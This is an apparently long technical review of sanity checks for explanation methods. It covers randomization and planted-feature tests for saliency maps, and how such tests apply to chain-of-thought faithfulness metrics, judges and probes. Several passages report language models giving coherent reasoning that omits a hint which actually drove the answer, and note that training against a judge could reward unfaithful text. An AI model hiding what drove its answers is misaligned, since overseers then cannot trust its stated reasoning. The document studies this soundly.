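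"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" runs the parameter randomization test in two ways. Cascading randomization starts at the output and works back toward the input. For Inception v3, a network trained to recognize objects in photographs, this meant randomizing the top block, computing new maps, randomizing the next block as well, and continuing through 17 stages until no trained weights remained. Layer-by-layer randomization scrambles one layer at a time and leaves the rest trained, which shows which layers a map depends on. The paper also tests smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and items of clothing.

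"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" uses three measures of similarity to compare maps. Spearman rank correlation measures how closely two maps agree in ranking pixels by importance, and the paper computes it both with the signs of the scores and with absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images patch by patch, and a third measure compares the directions of their edges.

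The gradient and GradCAM maps changed, so these methods passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps stayed almost the same no matter how much of the network was random. In one example, Adebayo and colleagues made a Guided Backpropagation map from a network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones, and another from the same network with completely random weights. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable, so a doctor shown either one could not have told whether the network had learned anything about bones.

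### Randomizing the labels

For the data randomization test, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" shuffled the labels of the digit and clothing images and trained new networks until they matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training examples. The shuffled labels have nothing to do with the images, so a network can only do this by memorising the examples, and it does no better than guessing on new images. The paper then compared each network's saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels, using the same test images for both.

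The gradient and GradCAM maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation maps also changed somewhat this time, but they still had positive scores over most of the digit, even though the network had learned nothing general about digits. A viewer could easily have taken them for sensible explanations. In the paper's medical example, if someone randomly reassigned the diagnoses in a set of CT scans and the explanations stayed the same, those explanations could not have shown how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

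### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector, like the one Tomsett and colleagues used as a baseline, marks where brightness changes sharply in an image, without using the network or its training data. On a photograph of a bird, it outlines the bird. A viewer who knows the network classified the photograph as a bird may take the outline as evidence that the network relied on the right part of the image. The saliency maps most similar to an edge detector's output came from Guided Backpropagation and its variants.

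Adebayo and colleagues also show how edges can appear in a map without any learning. They analyse a network with a single random 3 × 3 filter, followed by ReLU units and a sum. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby units are active. In a uniform area the same units are active everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the active units change, and so does the gradient. The outline therefore depends on the image and the network's architecture, and little on the particular weights.

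### What a pass or a fail means

An explanation method has an invariance if some change to the model or the data leaves its explanation the same. Adebayo and colleagues argue that a method can be rejected for a task if it has an invariance incompatible with that task. For example, a saliency map that doesn't depend on a network's weights is no use for debugging the network, but someone who only wants to know what the architecture tends to emphasise could still use it.

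Passing is much weaker evidence, since a program that drew random dots each time would pass both tests. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, calls the checks necessary but not sufficient. The gradient, for example, passes both tests but can still be misleading. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that a classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between its class scores, so adding the same function of the image to every score can change the gradients arbitrarily without changing any prediction. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) found that gradients could also highlight a part of the image that carried no information about the label.

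The gradient and GradCAM passed the 2018 paper's tests, but people often cite the paper as showing that saliency maps in general fail. For example, *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) overstates the result when it summarises the paper as finding that most gradient-based methods are invariant to both kinds of randomization. This confusion may come partly from an earlier workshop paper by the same group as the 2018 paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which made a broader claim. The full paper replaced it, and ends with the hope that it will lead to more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

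The problem also extends beyond Guided Backpropagation and its variants. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) tested eight methods that modify backpropagation, and all but DeepLIFT gave maps that were independent of the later layers' weights.

### Why some maps stay the same

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) analyzes Guided Backpropagation in a small network with random weights. Each filter is a random direction, and the ReLU units switch off every filter that points away from the current patch of the image. The remaining filters point at least partly towards the patch, so their average points straight at it. Guided Backpropagation adds these filters together with only positive coefficients, so the sum is roughly the image itself, whichever class is being explained. The ordinary gradient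 also uses negative coefficients, which cancel the positive ones on average and leave only noise.

Several other methods that Sixt and colleagues tested fail for a different reason. Some versions of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which distributes the class score backwards through the network, multiply together one matrix per layer, and these matrices have no negative entries. As the chain gets longer, the product approaches a matrix that sends every input in the same direction. The last layers can then change only the map's scale or sign. The last layer separates the classes, so maps for different classes can look alike. With one version of LRP, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" on the same photograph were almost identical.

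Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, give a single account of both families. They argue that these methods filter out negative terms, which pulls the map towards the input even when the weights are randomized. They interpret the maps as showing the input information the network uses, not as scores for each pixel. If so, the maps may still be useful, but not for the purpose most people have in mind.

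### Integrated Gradients and the choice of measure

Integrated Gradients passed or failed depending on how one compared the maps. The model with two inputs shows why. For a linear model with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives each input its weight times its value. (The 2018 paper has an extra factor of one half here, which is a slip and doesn't affect the argument.) Suppose the input is (10, 1):

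| Explanation | Weights (3, 1) | Weights (−1, 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | (3, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| Integrated Gradients | (30, 1) | (−10, 2) |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute values | (30, 1) | (10, 2) |

The first input goes from strongly supporting the output to strongly opposing it. Taking absolute values hides this reversal, because the input then ranks as the most important both times, with a score of 10 against 1.

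Adebayo and colleagues found the same difference between absolute and signed values in real networks. After they randomized several blocks, the shape of the bird was still visible in Integrated Gradients maps, and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high. The rank correlation of signed values, however, fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers.

*A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018), a reply to the workshop paper by two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, had already raised this problem. It also identifies a second cause of the high correlations. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical handwritten-digit image are black. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients always gives these pixels a score of zero, so any two maps of the same image agree on them. The paper shows that two lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 once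 the same half of the entries in each is set to zero.

When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation between the trained and randomized networks' maps fell from nearly 1 to about 0.4. It didn't fall further because both maps still contained the image as a factor. Multiplying the same digit by two unrelated sets of random numbers gave a correlation of 0.42. With signed values, the correlation was zero. They say this shows that the earlier evidence against the method was faulty, but doesn't make the method trustworthy.

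Kokhlikyan and colleagues tested the multiplier's effect by computing Integrated Gradients with and without it. On Inception, the maps without it looked random after they randomized the top few layers, while the maps with it kept the outline of the object. The SSIM was almost twice as high with the multiplier. The rank correlation with signs was close to zero for both versions, so a researcher who used only that measure would have seen no difference.

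They then repeated the test on BERT, a language model they had trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Randomizing the first layer was enough to change both versions. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, and a word's score is a sum over that list in which positive and negative terms tend to cancel. Text also has no outline for the multiplier to preserve. The same method can therefore look insensitive on photographs and sensitive on text because of the form of the data.

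### Does the outcome depend on the images?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the original experiments confused the effect of the method with the effect of the task. A handwritten-digit image contains only a digit, so a trained network has to use the digit and a random network may respond to it too. The two networks' saliency maps can then look alike even if the saliency method works perfectly.

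They state this in causal terms. The task determines what the trained network learns, and also which images the experimenter uses to test it. It is therefore a common cause that can distort the comparison. Let S(x; M) be the map for image x and model M, let Mₜ be a network trained on task t, and let M′ be a random network. To remove the distortion, one should average over tasks:

effect of the model on the map = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] × P(task t | image x)

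The original test used only natural tasks, for which the difference might be small anyway. Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should attend to something that a random one would not:

- They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect which images were incomplete.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit.
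- They put two small photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one that belonged to a particular group of five classes.

On all three, Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient gave visibly different maps for trained and random networks. In the espresso example, the trained network's map covered only the espresso, while the random network's map covered both photographs.

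This is compatible with Nie and colleagues' theory that Guided Backpropagation returns roughly the whole image when the weights are random. The test result then depends on whether the trained network's map also looks like the whole image, which is less likely if half the image is irrelevant. So Guided Backpropagation can depend on the model. However, Yona and Greenfeld present mainly example maps, without similarity scores, and their tasks don't remove the problem for the X-rays, where a user still couldn't distinguish a trained network from a random one.

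Both methods pass the tests on the redesigned tasks, so Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the tests give no reason to prefer one over the other. They accept that nobody should use a method that ignores the model, but they think this requirement may be too weak to tell existing methods apart.

### What randomization leaves intact

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) first showed that randomization tests can contradict corruption tests. They replaced the patches ranked highest by each saliency method with blurred copies in 1,000 photographs. Blurring the patches ranked highest by Guided Backpropagation or LRP lowered the networks' confidence much more than blurring those ranked highest by gradients or Integrated Gradients. By this measure, Guided Backpropagation and LRP were the better methods, although they do badly on randomization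 tests. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that blurring shares a weakness with other corruption tests, which is that it gives the network unusual images. But they also identify two problems with the randomization test that don't depend on the blurring results.

The first is that noise lowers the similarity between maps. SSIM compares two patches A and B using a product of two terms, one of which is

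(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the patches are unrelated noise, σ_AB is zero and the whole term is close to zero. Random noise therefore gets almost the best possible result on a test where low similarity counts as good. Gradients in deep networks behave a lot like noise, so they may owe part of their good result to this. The test can't separate the effect of the new weights from the noise that was already in the maps.

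The second problem is that randomizing from the top leaves much of the network unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to the grass in a photograph, the randomized upper layers can't respond to it either, and a faithful map should leave the grass blank before and after randomization. Strongly active units also tend to remain influential. Suppose a unit in the first randomized layer receives two groups with the same number of signals, and the signals in one group are ten times as strong. By Binder and colleagues' formula, the weaker group has only about a 3% chance of matching a positive contribution from the stronger one. In networks with skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, randomizing a layer may barely change the output, in which case a map that changed completely would be less faithful.

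This second objection mostly concerns the early stages of the cascade. Guided Backpropagation maps still hadn't changed by the last stage, when no trained weights remained. Binder and colleagues don't dispute that an explanation should respond to the model's weights, but they recommend using the test only to check whether randomization changes a method's maps at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

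Researchers still disagree about how to measure the similarity between maps. *Playing the network backward* (2026), which proposes a new saliency method, cites Binder and colleagues as its reason for using the rank correlation of absolute values instead of SSIM. But Binder and colleagues proved that noise lowers rank correlation too, and Sundararajan and Taly had objected to using absolute values. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which tests an image classifier with built-in explanations, shows how much the measures can differ. After full randomization, its maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the originals, which by itself would suggest a clear failure, but only 10.9% of the most important tenth of the patches were the same, close to the 10% expected by chance. Smooth maps with no negative values have a high cosine similarity almost regardless of where their peaks are.

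### Two proposed repairs

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, first examined the order in which layers are randomized. Randomizing either the top or the bottom layer alone reduced their networks' accuracy to chance. But the saliency maps, including those from Guided Backpropagation, changed more when randomization started at the bottom layer than when it started at the top. A network's accuracy can therefore fall to chance while most of its internal processing stays the same, and a test that starts at the top will make some methods look less sensitive than they are.

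Their first repair, Smooth MPRT (for "model parameter randomisation test"), deals with noise. It adds slight random noise to the image 50 times, computes a map for each copy, and averages them. It does this for the trained network and for the randomized one, then compares the two averages:

score = similarity(average map of trained network, average map of randomized network)

Averaging cancels much of the noise, so a method can no longer do well just because its maps are noisy. Gradient-based methods did worse under this version, as Binder and colleagues' argument predicts, while Guided Backpropagation hardly changed. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only modestly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on another. Either noise explains only a small part of the original differences, or averaging doesn't remove enough of it. Averaging also requires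 computing 50 times as many maps, and it evaluates a smoother map than the one a user would see.

The second repair, Efficient MPRT, doesn't compare the maps pixel by pixel at all. It measures how complex each map is and calculates how much the complexity rises after full randomization:

score = (H_random − H_trained) / H_trained

H is the entropy of the map's scores, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of pixels in each bin when the scores are sorted into bins. It is low if most pixels have similar scores and high if the scores are spread evenly over many values. With four bins, if a trained network's map has 70% of its pixels in one bin and 10% in each of the others, its entropy is 0.94. If the randomized network's map has 25% in each bin, its entropy is 1.39, and the test score is 0.47. The idea is that a random network's output is less informative, so a faithful map of it should look more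 disordered.

This needs only two maps per image and avoids the problems with similarity measures and the order of layers. But the bins don't record where the pixels are. If randomization moved the highlighted area to the other side of the photograph without otherwise changing the scores, the result would be zero, even though the explanation had changed completely.

Efficient MPRT also changed the rankings. It placed Guided Backpropagation above the gradient, reversing the best-known result of the 2018 paper. It gave maps of pure noise lower scores than the original test did, as it should, but in some settings it still ranked them above real methods such as GradCAM. No method came first on every task. Every method's maps changed to some degree under randomization, so Hedström and colleagues conclude that all the methods pass the yes-or-no form of the test that Binder and colleagues recommend.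 This conflicts with the original verdict on Guided Backpropagation, and the disagreement is partly about how much change is enough to pass.

Hedström and colleagues then checked whether each version of the test gave stable results under small disturbances to the images or the network, and different results under large ones. Across 16 combinations of network, dataset and set of saliency methods, the original version never scored highest. But all three versions scored between 0.52 and 0.74, where 1 is perfect, and some of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. In Tomsett and colleagues' terms, this is evidence about reliability, not validity.

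## Randomization tests applied to faithfulness metrics

No published study seems to have run a parameter randomization test on a chain-of-thought faithfulness metric. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists the test as applicable to natural-language explanations, but the studies it cites are about other kinds of explanation. In one respect the test is easier to run on a metric than on a saliency map, because a metric outputs a single number. The experimenter changes the model and checks whether the number changes as it should. However, it is hard to know how the number should change, and most answers are predictions from the metrics' formulas.

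### Fully random weights

A language model with random weights writes strings of unrelated tokens, and its answers barely depend on the meaning of its input. On a question with four options, it might assign each a probability of about 0.25, with or without a chain of thought. In the continuous scores of Zaman and Srivastava, p and p′ would then be almost equal. The scores for early answering, adding mistakes and filler tokens would all be about 0 (completely unfaithful), but the paraphrasing score, which is 1 − (p − p′), would be about 1 (perfectly faithful).

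Other metrics would behave erratically. Binary scores depend on which option is slightly ahead. If one letter leads whatever the text, the answer never changes, and if the options are nearly tied, any edit can change it. The outcome could differ between sets of random weights, so it would make sense to use several, as *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) recommends for randomization checks in general. The verbalization rate might be undefined, because it divides by the number of switches to the hinted answer, which may be zero. CC-SHAP rescales each list of contributions to a fixed total size, so tiny fluctuations would look like a normal result.

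If a trained model relies on its reasoning, it will score well above 0 on the first three metrics. Randomizing the weights changes these scores, so the metrics would pass. But a metric that only measured whether a model can read would also pass. A metric could also fail unfairly if the trained model already knows the answer. The model's dependence score may then correctly be near 0, and randomization would not change it.

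Weak trained models show much the same pattern. GPT-2 hardly ever changed its answer, so it scored 0% on early answering and filler tokens and 100% on paraphrasing. Parcalabescu and Frank recommend CC-SHAP, a measure of self-consistency, for such models because it doesn't require the answer to change. But on a task with two options, GPT-2 had the highest CC-SHAP score for chains of thought of all 11 models, at 0.35, even though it answered 49% of the questions correctly and so was apparently guessing.

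### Accuracy as a baseline

*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) examined a measure that Lanham and colleagues had used to compare models of different sizes. The measure is the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought, and a higher share counts as less faithful. On easy school science questions, a model with only 70 million parameters gave the same answer both times on every question, so its unfaithfulness score was 100%. It was right 22.8% of the time, about as often as guessing.

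The model was mostly choosing the same letter regardless of the question. When Bentham and colleagues listed the options in one order for the run with reasoning and another for the run without, the score fell to 25%, as one would expect from a model that always picks the same one of four letters. They therefore proposed a correction:

normalized unfaithfulness = share of answers that stay the same with and without a chain of thought ÷ share of letters that stay the same when the options are shuffled

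Bentham and colleagues calculate the divisor from two runs without a chain of thought. Across three model families and eight question sets, the original score had almost no relationship with accuracy (R² = 0.025, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship). After the correction, R² was 0.740, with more accurate models scoring as less faithful. R² was 0.862 when they used different option orders instead of the divisor, although they point out that this changes two things at once. They doubt that better models are automatically less faithful, and advise against using the rate of changed answers to measure faithfulness.

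Some of this correlation comes from how the score is calculated. On the school science questions, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters was 92.35% accurate without reasoning and 91.80% with it. The two sets of correct answers must overlap on at least 84.15% of the questions, so the original unfaithfulness score, which was 91.89%, could not have been below 84%, however faithful the reasoning was. Normalizing the score strengthens the correlation, because an accurate model changes its letter to match the right answer when the options are shuffled, which makes the divisor smaller and the normalized score larger. The R² of 0.740 is therefore a poor guide to how faithfulness and accuracy are related, but the score's built-in dependence on accuracy strengthens the case against the metric.

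Accuracy is a useful baseline for other metrics too. Angdembay and colleagues found that, on human-labelled chains of thought, a wrong answer predicted unfaithfulness (AUROC 0.696) at least as well as any metric except an AI judge (0.782).

### A metric that could not tell trained models from random ones

Researchers have randomized transformers to test a metric for a different kind of explanation, written descriptions of the features in a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a language model's internal activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. Another model writes a description of each feature. In the main version of the metric, a scoring model receives a description and a set of texts with some words marked, and predicts whether the marked words are the ones that activate the feature. The score is the area under the ROC curve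 (AUROC) for these predictions.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this procedure on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They then replaced the weights with random numbers with the same mean and variance, and trained new autoencoders. The scores of the trained and randomized versions overlapped for the largest model, and the gap was clearer for the smallest. As a control, they gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word. The scores in this control were close to chance, so the metric could give a low result when there was nothing to describe.

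The descriptions of the random networks may have been accurate, in which case the metric didn't fail. Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network preserves some of the structure of its input. A feature might respond to one particular word, and a description that names the word would be correct. A different measurement did distinguish trained models from random ones. Features in later layers were less tied to single words in trained models but stayed simple in random models. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score isn't enough to show that autoencoders have found something the model learned. They don't conclude that autoencoders learn nothing from training.

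The same ambiguity would arise if a chain-of-thought metric gave similar scores to a trained model and a random one. The metric would have failed only if the two models' chains of thought differed in faithfulness, and it is hard to say what a faithful account of a random network would be.

### The same text with a different model

A more informative test would use two models that can both read text. Model A writes a chain of thought, and the experimenter computes the metric on that text once with A and once with model B. If the metric measures whether the text describes A's reasoning, the score should change when B reaches the answer in a different way. If the score stayed the same across many models that reach the answer differently, the metric would be measuring a property of the text, such as how strongly it points to one answer.

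Nobody seems to have published this test for a faithfulness metric, but there is some evidence of how corruption metrics would do. In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) gave five models each other's chains of thought on 100 medical calculations, after using another model to remove any explicit statement of the answer. Sharing a chain raised agreement between models from 25% to 66%, including some agreement on wrong answers. GPT-OSS-20B got 45% right with no reasoning text, but only 24% with text from a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

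The larger model evidently used the smaller model's text, even to its disadvantage. A corruption metric would probably, and correctly, show strong dependence on that text. But the text does not record how GPT-OSS-20B would have approached the problem, so a high score would be wrong as a measure of faithfulness in that sense. People use these metrics to measure both whether a model depends on the text and whether the text records the model's own approach, and the test would help to separate the two.

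An earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, could replace model B. Suppose an early copy can follow written reasoning but can't solve the pens problem unaided, while a later copy can solve it alone. If both are given the same text, a dependence score should be high for the early copy and could be lower for the later one. An unchanged score might mean that the metric is insensitive to the model, but the experimenter would need separate evidence, such as accuracy without any text, that the model's way of answering had changed. Binder and colleagues made a similar point about saliency maps, which can fail a randomization test for reasons other than insensitivity to the model's parameters.

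Some metrics would fail by design. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, break faithfulness down into three properties:

- Sufficiency: the text contains enough information to determine the answer.
- Completeness: once the text is known, the prompt adds little information about the answer.
- Necessity: changing the text changes the answer.

Jia and colleagues measure sufficiency as H_q(A | C), the uncertainty about answer A that remains when an outside model q reads the chain C. They chose an outside model to avoid circularity, so replacing the model that wrote the chain while keeping the text fixed can't change the score. They don't treat sufficiency as enough by itself, and they note that no one can establish necessity just by reading a transcript.

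To check their metrics, they compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%, so they expected Qwen to score as more faithful. The sufficiency score, which is computed without querying either model, ranked Qwen higher. One of the necessity scores, which queries the models to measure how far the answer's probabilities shift when the model can't use the chain, ranked DeepSeek higher. The comparison is weak evidence about either score, because a metric unrelated to faithfulness would have an even chance of ranking two models correctly, and the verbalization rate is itself a faithfulness metric.

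### A judge that reads only the text

A judge that sees only the question, the chain of thought and the answer fails a fixed-text version of the parameter randomization test. In this version, an experimenter keeps all three fixed and replaces the weights of the model that wrote the chain of thought, even with random numbers. The judge's rating should not change, because its inputs are the same. Similarly, an edge detector can outline a bird in a photograph without using the network that classified the photograph.

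The natural reply is that the model wrote the text, unlike a photograph, so the text carries evidence about the model. A teacher can often tell from a pupil's working whether the pupil understood the problem, and a judge might be able to do the same with a model's chain of thought.

This reply is right that judges can detect problems in a text. In *C2-Faith* (2026), a benchmark for judges, DeepSeek-V3.1 detected 94.7% of the deliberately altered chains, although it also flagged 29.6% of the unaltered ones. But an altered step is a flaw in the text, and a judge can find it without knowing anything about the model that wrote the rest.

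Suppose instead that two models write identical text for different reasons. Model A solves the pens problem by writing the three steps and using them. Model B memorized the answer during training and writes the same three steps because it has learned to produce a derivation for any answer it gives. Only A's account is faithful, but the judge has to rate both equally because it reads the same text in each case. On pairs like this its AUROC is exactly 0.5, counting ties as half, and a more capable judge would do no better.

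A corruption metric might distinguish A from B. If the experimenter changes 84, the number of pens Maya bought, to 94 throughout the text, A should answer 85, while B should still answer 75.

The text of a chain of thought can therefore be good evidence about models in general without showing whether a particular model's chain is faithful. Suppose that 90% of chains with similar text are faithful. From the text alone, a judge can do no better than give each one a 90% chance of being faithful. If developers then trained models to write text that the judge rated as faithful, the true share might fall to 50%, but the judge would still give the same text 90%.

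Real cases can come close to this. Angdembay and colleagues show an algebra problem that Llama-3.1-8B got wrong without help. When they hinted at the correct option, the model wrote a coherent derivation of that option without mentioning the hint. They say an outside observer could not distinguish the result from genuine reasoning.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes a way to compare a judge's estimate of a reasoning step's effect with the measured effect. The judge reads the text and estimates how much the step changed the chance of reaching the final answer. The experimenters measure the actual change by having the model continue many times from just before and just after the step. This could be combined with the swap of models by having a different model write the continuations. The measured change might then be different, but the judge's estimate would be the same.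 Repeating this with several models would show how much of the judge's success comes from general knowledge of what reasoning usually looks like.

### Self-consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank call the existing faithfulness tests measures of self-consistency because the tests check only whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other. An answer and an explanation could be consistent even if separate parts of the network produced them, perhaps with no parameters in common. The same parameters could also produce an answer and an explanation that contradict each other. Parcalabescu and Frank think that judging faithfulness requires looking inside the model, and that even then it is unclear how much the processes producing the answer and the explanation would need to share.

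This argument is strongest for explanations that a model writes after answering. A chain of thought comes before the answer, and the model reads it while producing the answer. If changing 84 to 94 changes the answer to 85, the text influenced the answer, which is more than a check that two statements agree could show. But the edit doesn't show how the model used the number, or whether something missing from the text also mattered. If someone trained model B to respond to every edit exactly as A does, no test based on outputs could distinguish them. Matching A on every possible edit would be difficult in practice, so varied tests can still rule out many unfaithful models.

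### Mismatched answers

Another design keeps the model and the text but changes the answer that the text is supposed to explain. An experimenter could pair the pens derivation with 120, the answer to a question about trains. A valid faithfulness metric should give this pair its lowest score. If the pair scored nearly as high as the original, the metric would be measuring the quality of the writing.

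Most metrics should pass easily. A model that has read the pens derivation will almost never answer 120, whether or not the text is corrupted, so p, p′ and the difference between them are all near 0. Paraphrasing is an exception. Its score, 1 − (p − p′), comes to about 1, which would mean that the pens derivation is an almost perfectly faithful explanation of the answer about trains.

A harder version would use two questions with the same answer. Five boxes of 15 pencils also make 75, so the experimenter could put that derivation after the original question about pens. The model may well answer 75 after reading it and become less sure when the derivation is corrupted. A corruption metric would then give a high score even though the derivation solves a different problem. That result would show that the metric measures the link between text and answer but not whether the text fits the question.

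The closest published experiment is the control in which Mitsuhashi and colleagues had a model unlearn a sentence from another question's chain of thought. With multiple-choice questions, an experimenter would also have to leave out pairs where the borrowed answer has the same letter as the original.

### Shuffled labels

The data randomization test applies directly to detectors trained on chains labelled faithful or unfaithful. Researchers can shuffle the labels, retrain the detector and test it on new chains. It should do no better than chance. If it does better, the experiment has a flaw, such as test chains that also appeared in the training data.

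Early answering and similar metrics aren't trained on labels, so shuffling the evaluation labels only shows how high an AUROC could arise by chance. There are 20 ways to label three of the first section's six invented chains faithful and three unfaithful. Two of these give the metric an AUROC of 8/9 or more, so a result at least as high as the one it got would occur by chance 10% of the time. Word count's AUROC of 1 would occur in only one of the 20 cases, so it passes the test more convincingly than the metric does.

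This happens because shuffling breaks the labels' link with length as well as with faithfulness. A better test would swap labels only between chains of similar length. Of the six chains, only C and F, at 160 and 140 words, are close in length and have different labels, and one pair is too few for this test.

Angdembay and colleagues did publish a label-shuffling test, for probes that detect unfaithful reasoning. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations. They trained one for each layer of the network. If a researcher picks the best layer afterwards, its AUROC will tend to be above 0.5 even with meaningless labels, so they repeated the choice of layer for each shuffle. Their p-value is

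p = (1 + number of shuffles that did at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of shuffles)

With 200 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. The paper describes the procedure as also controlling for memorization and cites earlier work on probes in language research.

In that work, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether an accurate probe shows that a model represents grammar, or only that the probe has learned the task. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they made a control task by giving each word a random tag. "Dog" might get tag 17 wherever it appeared. The tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only succeed by memorizing them. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

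| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear classifier | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |

The neural network probe could learn arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo than the other probe's similar accuracy. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

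The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes. Researchers would have to adapt these tasks to use them with chains of thought. Hewitt and Liang could test memorization because the same words appear in the training and test data. Most chains of thought appear only once, so a detector that memorized a random label for each one in training would still perform at chance on new ones.

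The benchmark that Angdembay and colleagues used has about 3.8 chains per question because several models answered the same questions. A researcher could give each question a random label, apply it to all of that question's chains, and divide those chains between training and testing. A detector that predicted the random labels well would be recognizing questions, and its success with the real labels might come partly from the same ability. Putting all of a question's chains in either the training set or the test set would prevent that ability from raising the detector's score.

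Low selectivity could come from the model's activations rather than the detector. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the probes used a random model's activations, so that accuracy depends on the model as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that predicting random word tags may be too easy, since a lookup table with no learned parameters can do it for every word in the training data. A detector might likewise predict random question labels because the model's activations make the question easy to identify.

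## Planted-feature tests for saliency maps

A saliency map can pass the randomization tests without being right. A planted-feature test checks whether it is right, in three steps:

1. Build training data in which a known feature, such as a watermark, is the only thing that predicts the label.
2. Train a model on the data and confirm that it uses the feature.
3. Compute saliency maps and measure how far they point to the feature.

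Random dots would pass a randomization test but should fail this one, because most of them would land outside the watermark. Step 2, the manipulation check, has turned out to be harder than it looks.

### Objects pasted onto scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks onto pictures of places such as bamboo forests and bedrooms. They used ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene, with 1,000 images of each combination. They then trained one classifier to name the object and another to name the scene. To check what each classifier used, they removed the object or the scene:

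| Test images | Object classifier | Scene classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Object on scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Guessing would give 10%, so each classifier needed its own target and could do without the other.

A dog should get more attribution for the object classifier than for the scene classifier, though nobody knows exactly how much it should get. Yang and Kim therefore scored each method on the difference between the two. A method that gave every pixel zero attribution would give the dog the right attribution for the scene classifier, but its score would be zero because the two attributions would be equal.

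They also varied the dog's importance in small steps by adding dogs to anywhere from one to all ten scene classes. When only bamboo forests had dogs, removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When all ten classes had dogs, accuracy fell only from 95% to 93%. GradCAM's attributions closely followed this decline in importance. The dog's edges stayed visible in Guided Backpropagation maps throughout.

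Yang and Kim also measured false positives. They adjusted the pixels of a dog until adding it to a scene barely changed the classifier's output. Most methods still gave the dog's region much more attribution than before in over 80% of images, although GradCAM and the plain gradient did not. But the gradient did badly on the comparison between classifiers, so the ranking of methods depended on the measure. Yang and Kim expect that a method that fails this easier test will probably fail harder ones, but they don't promise that a method that does well on their images will do well on natural ones.

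### Proving that the model needs the feature

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted bugs by giving a model misleading training data, replacing its trained weights with random ones, or testing it on images unlike those it had learned from. For the main data bug, they put every bird in front of sky and every dog in front of bamboo. The model then classified empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy.

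They used SSIM to compare the maps from 15 methods with two versions of the correct answer. The first version put all the importance on the background. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two variants of SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored below 0.08. The second version weighted the background by the method's own map of the same background without an animal. All 15 methods scored at least 0.78 against this version, and the two SmoothGrad variants scored highest. But the second version comes partly from the method being tested. An edge detector would also score well against it, because the detector outlines the same bamboo whether or not a dog is present.

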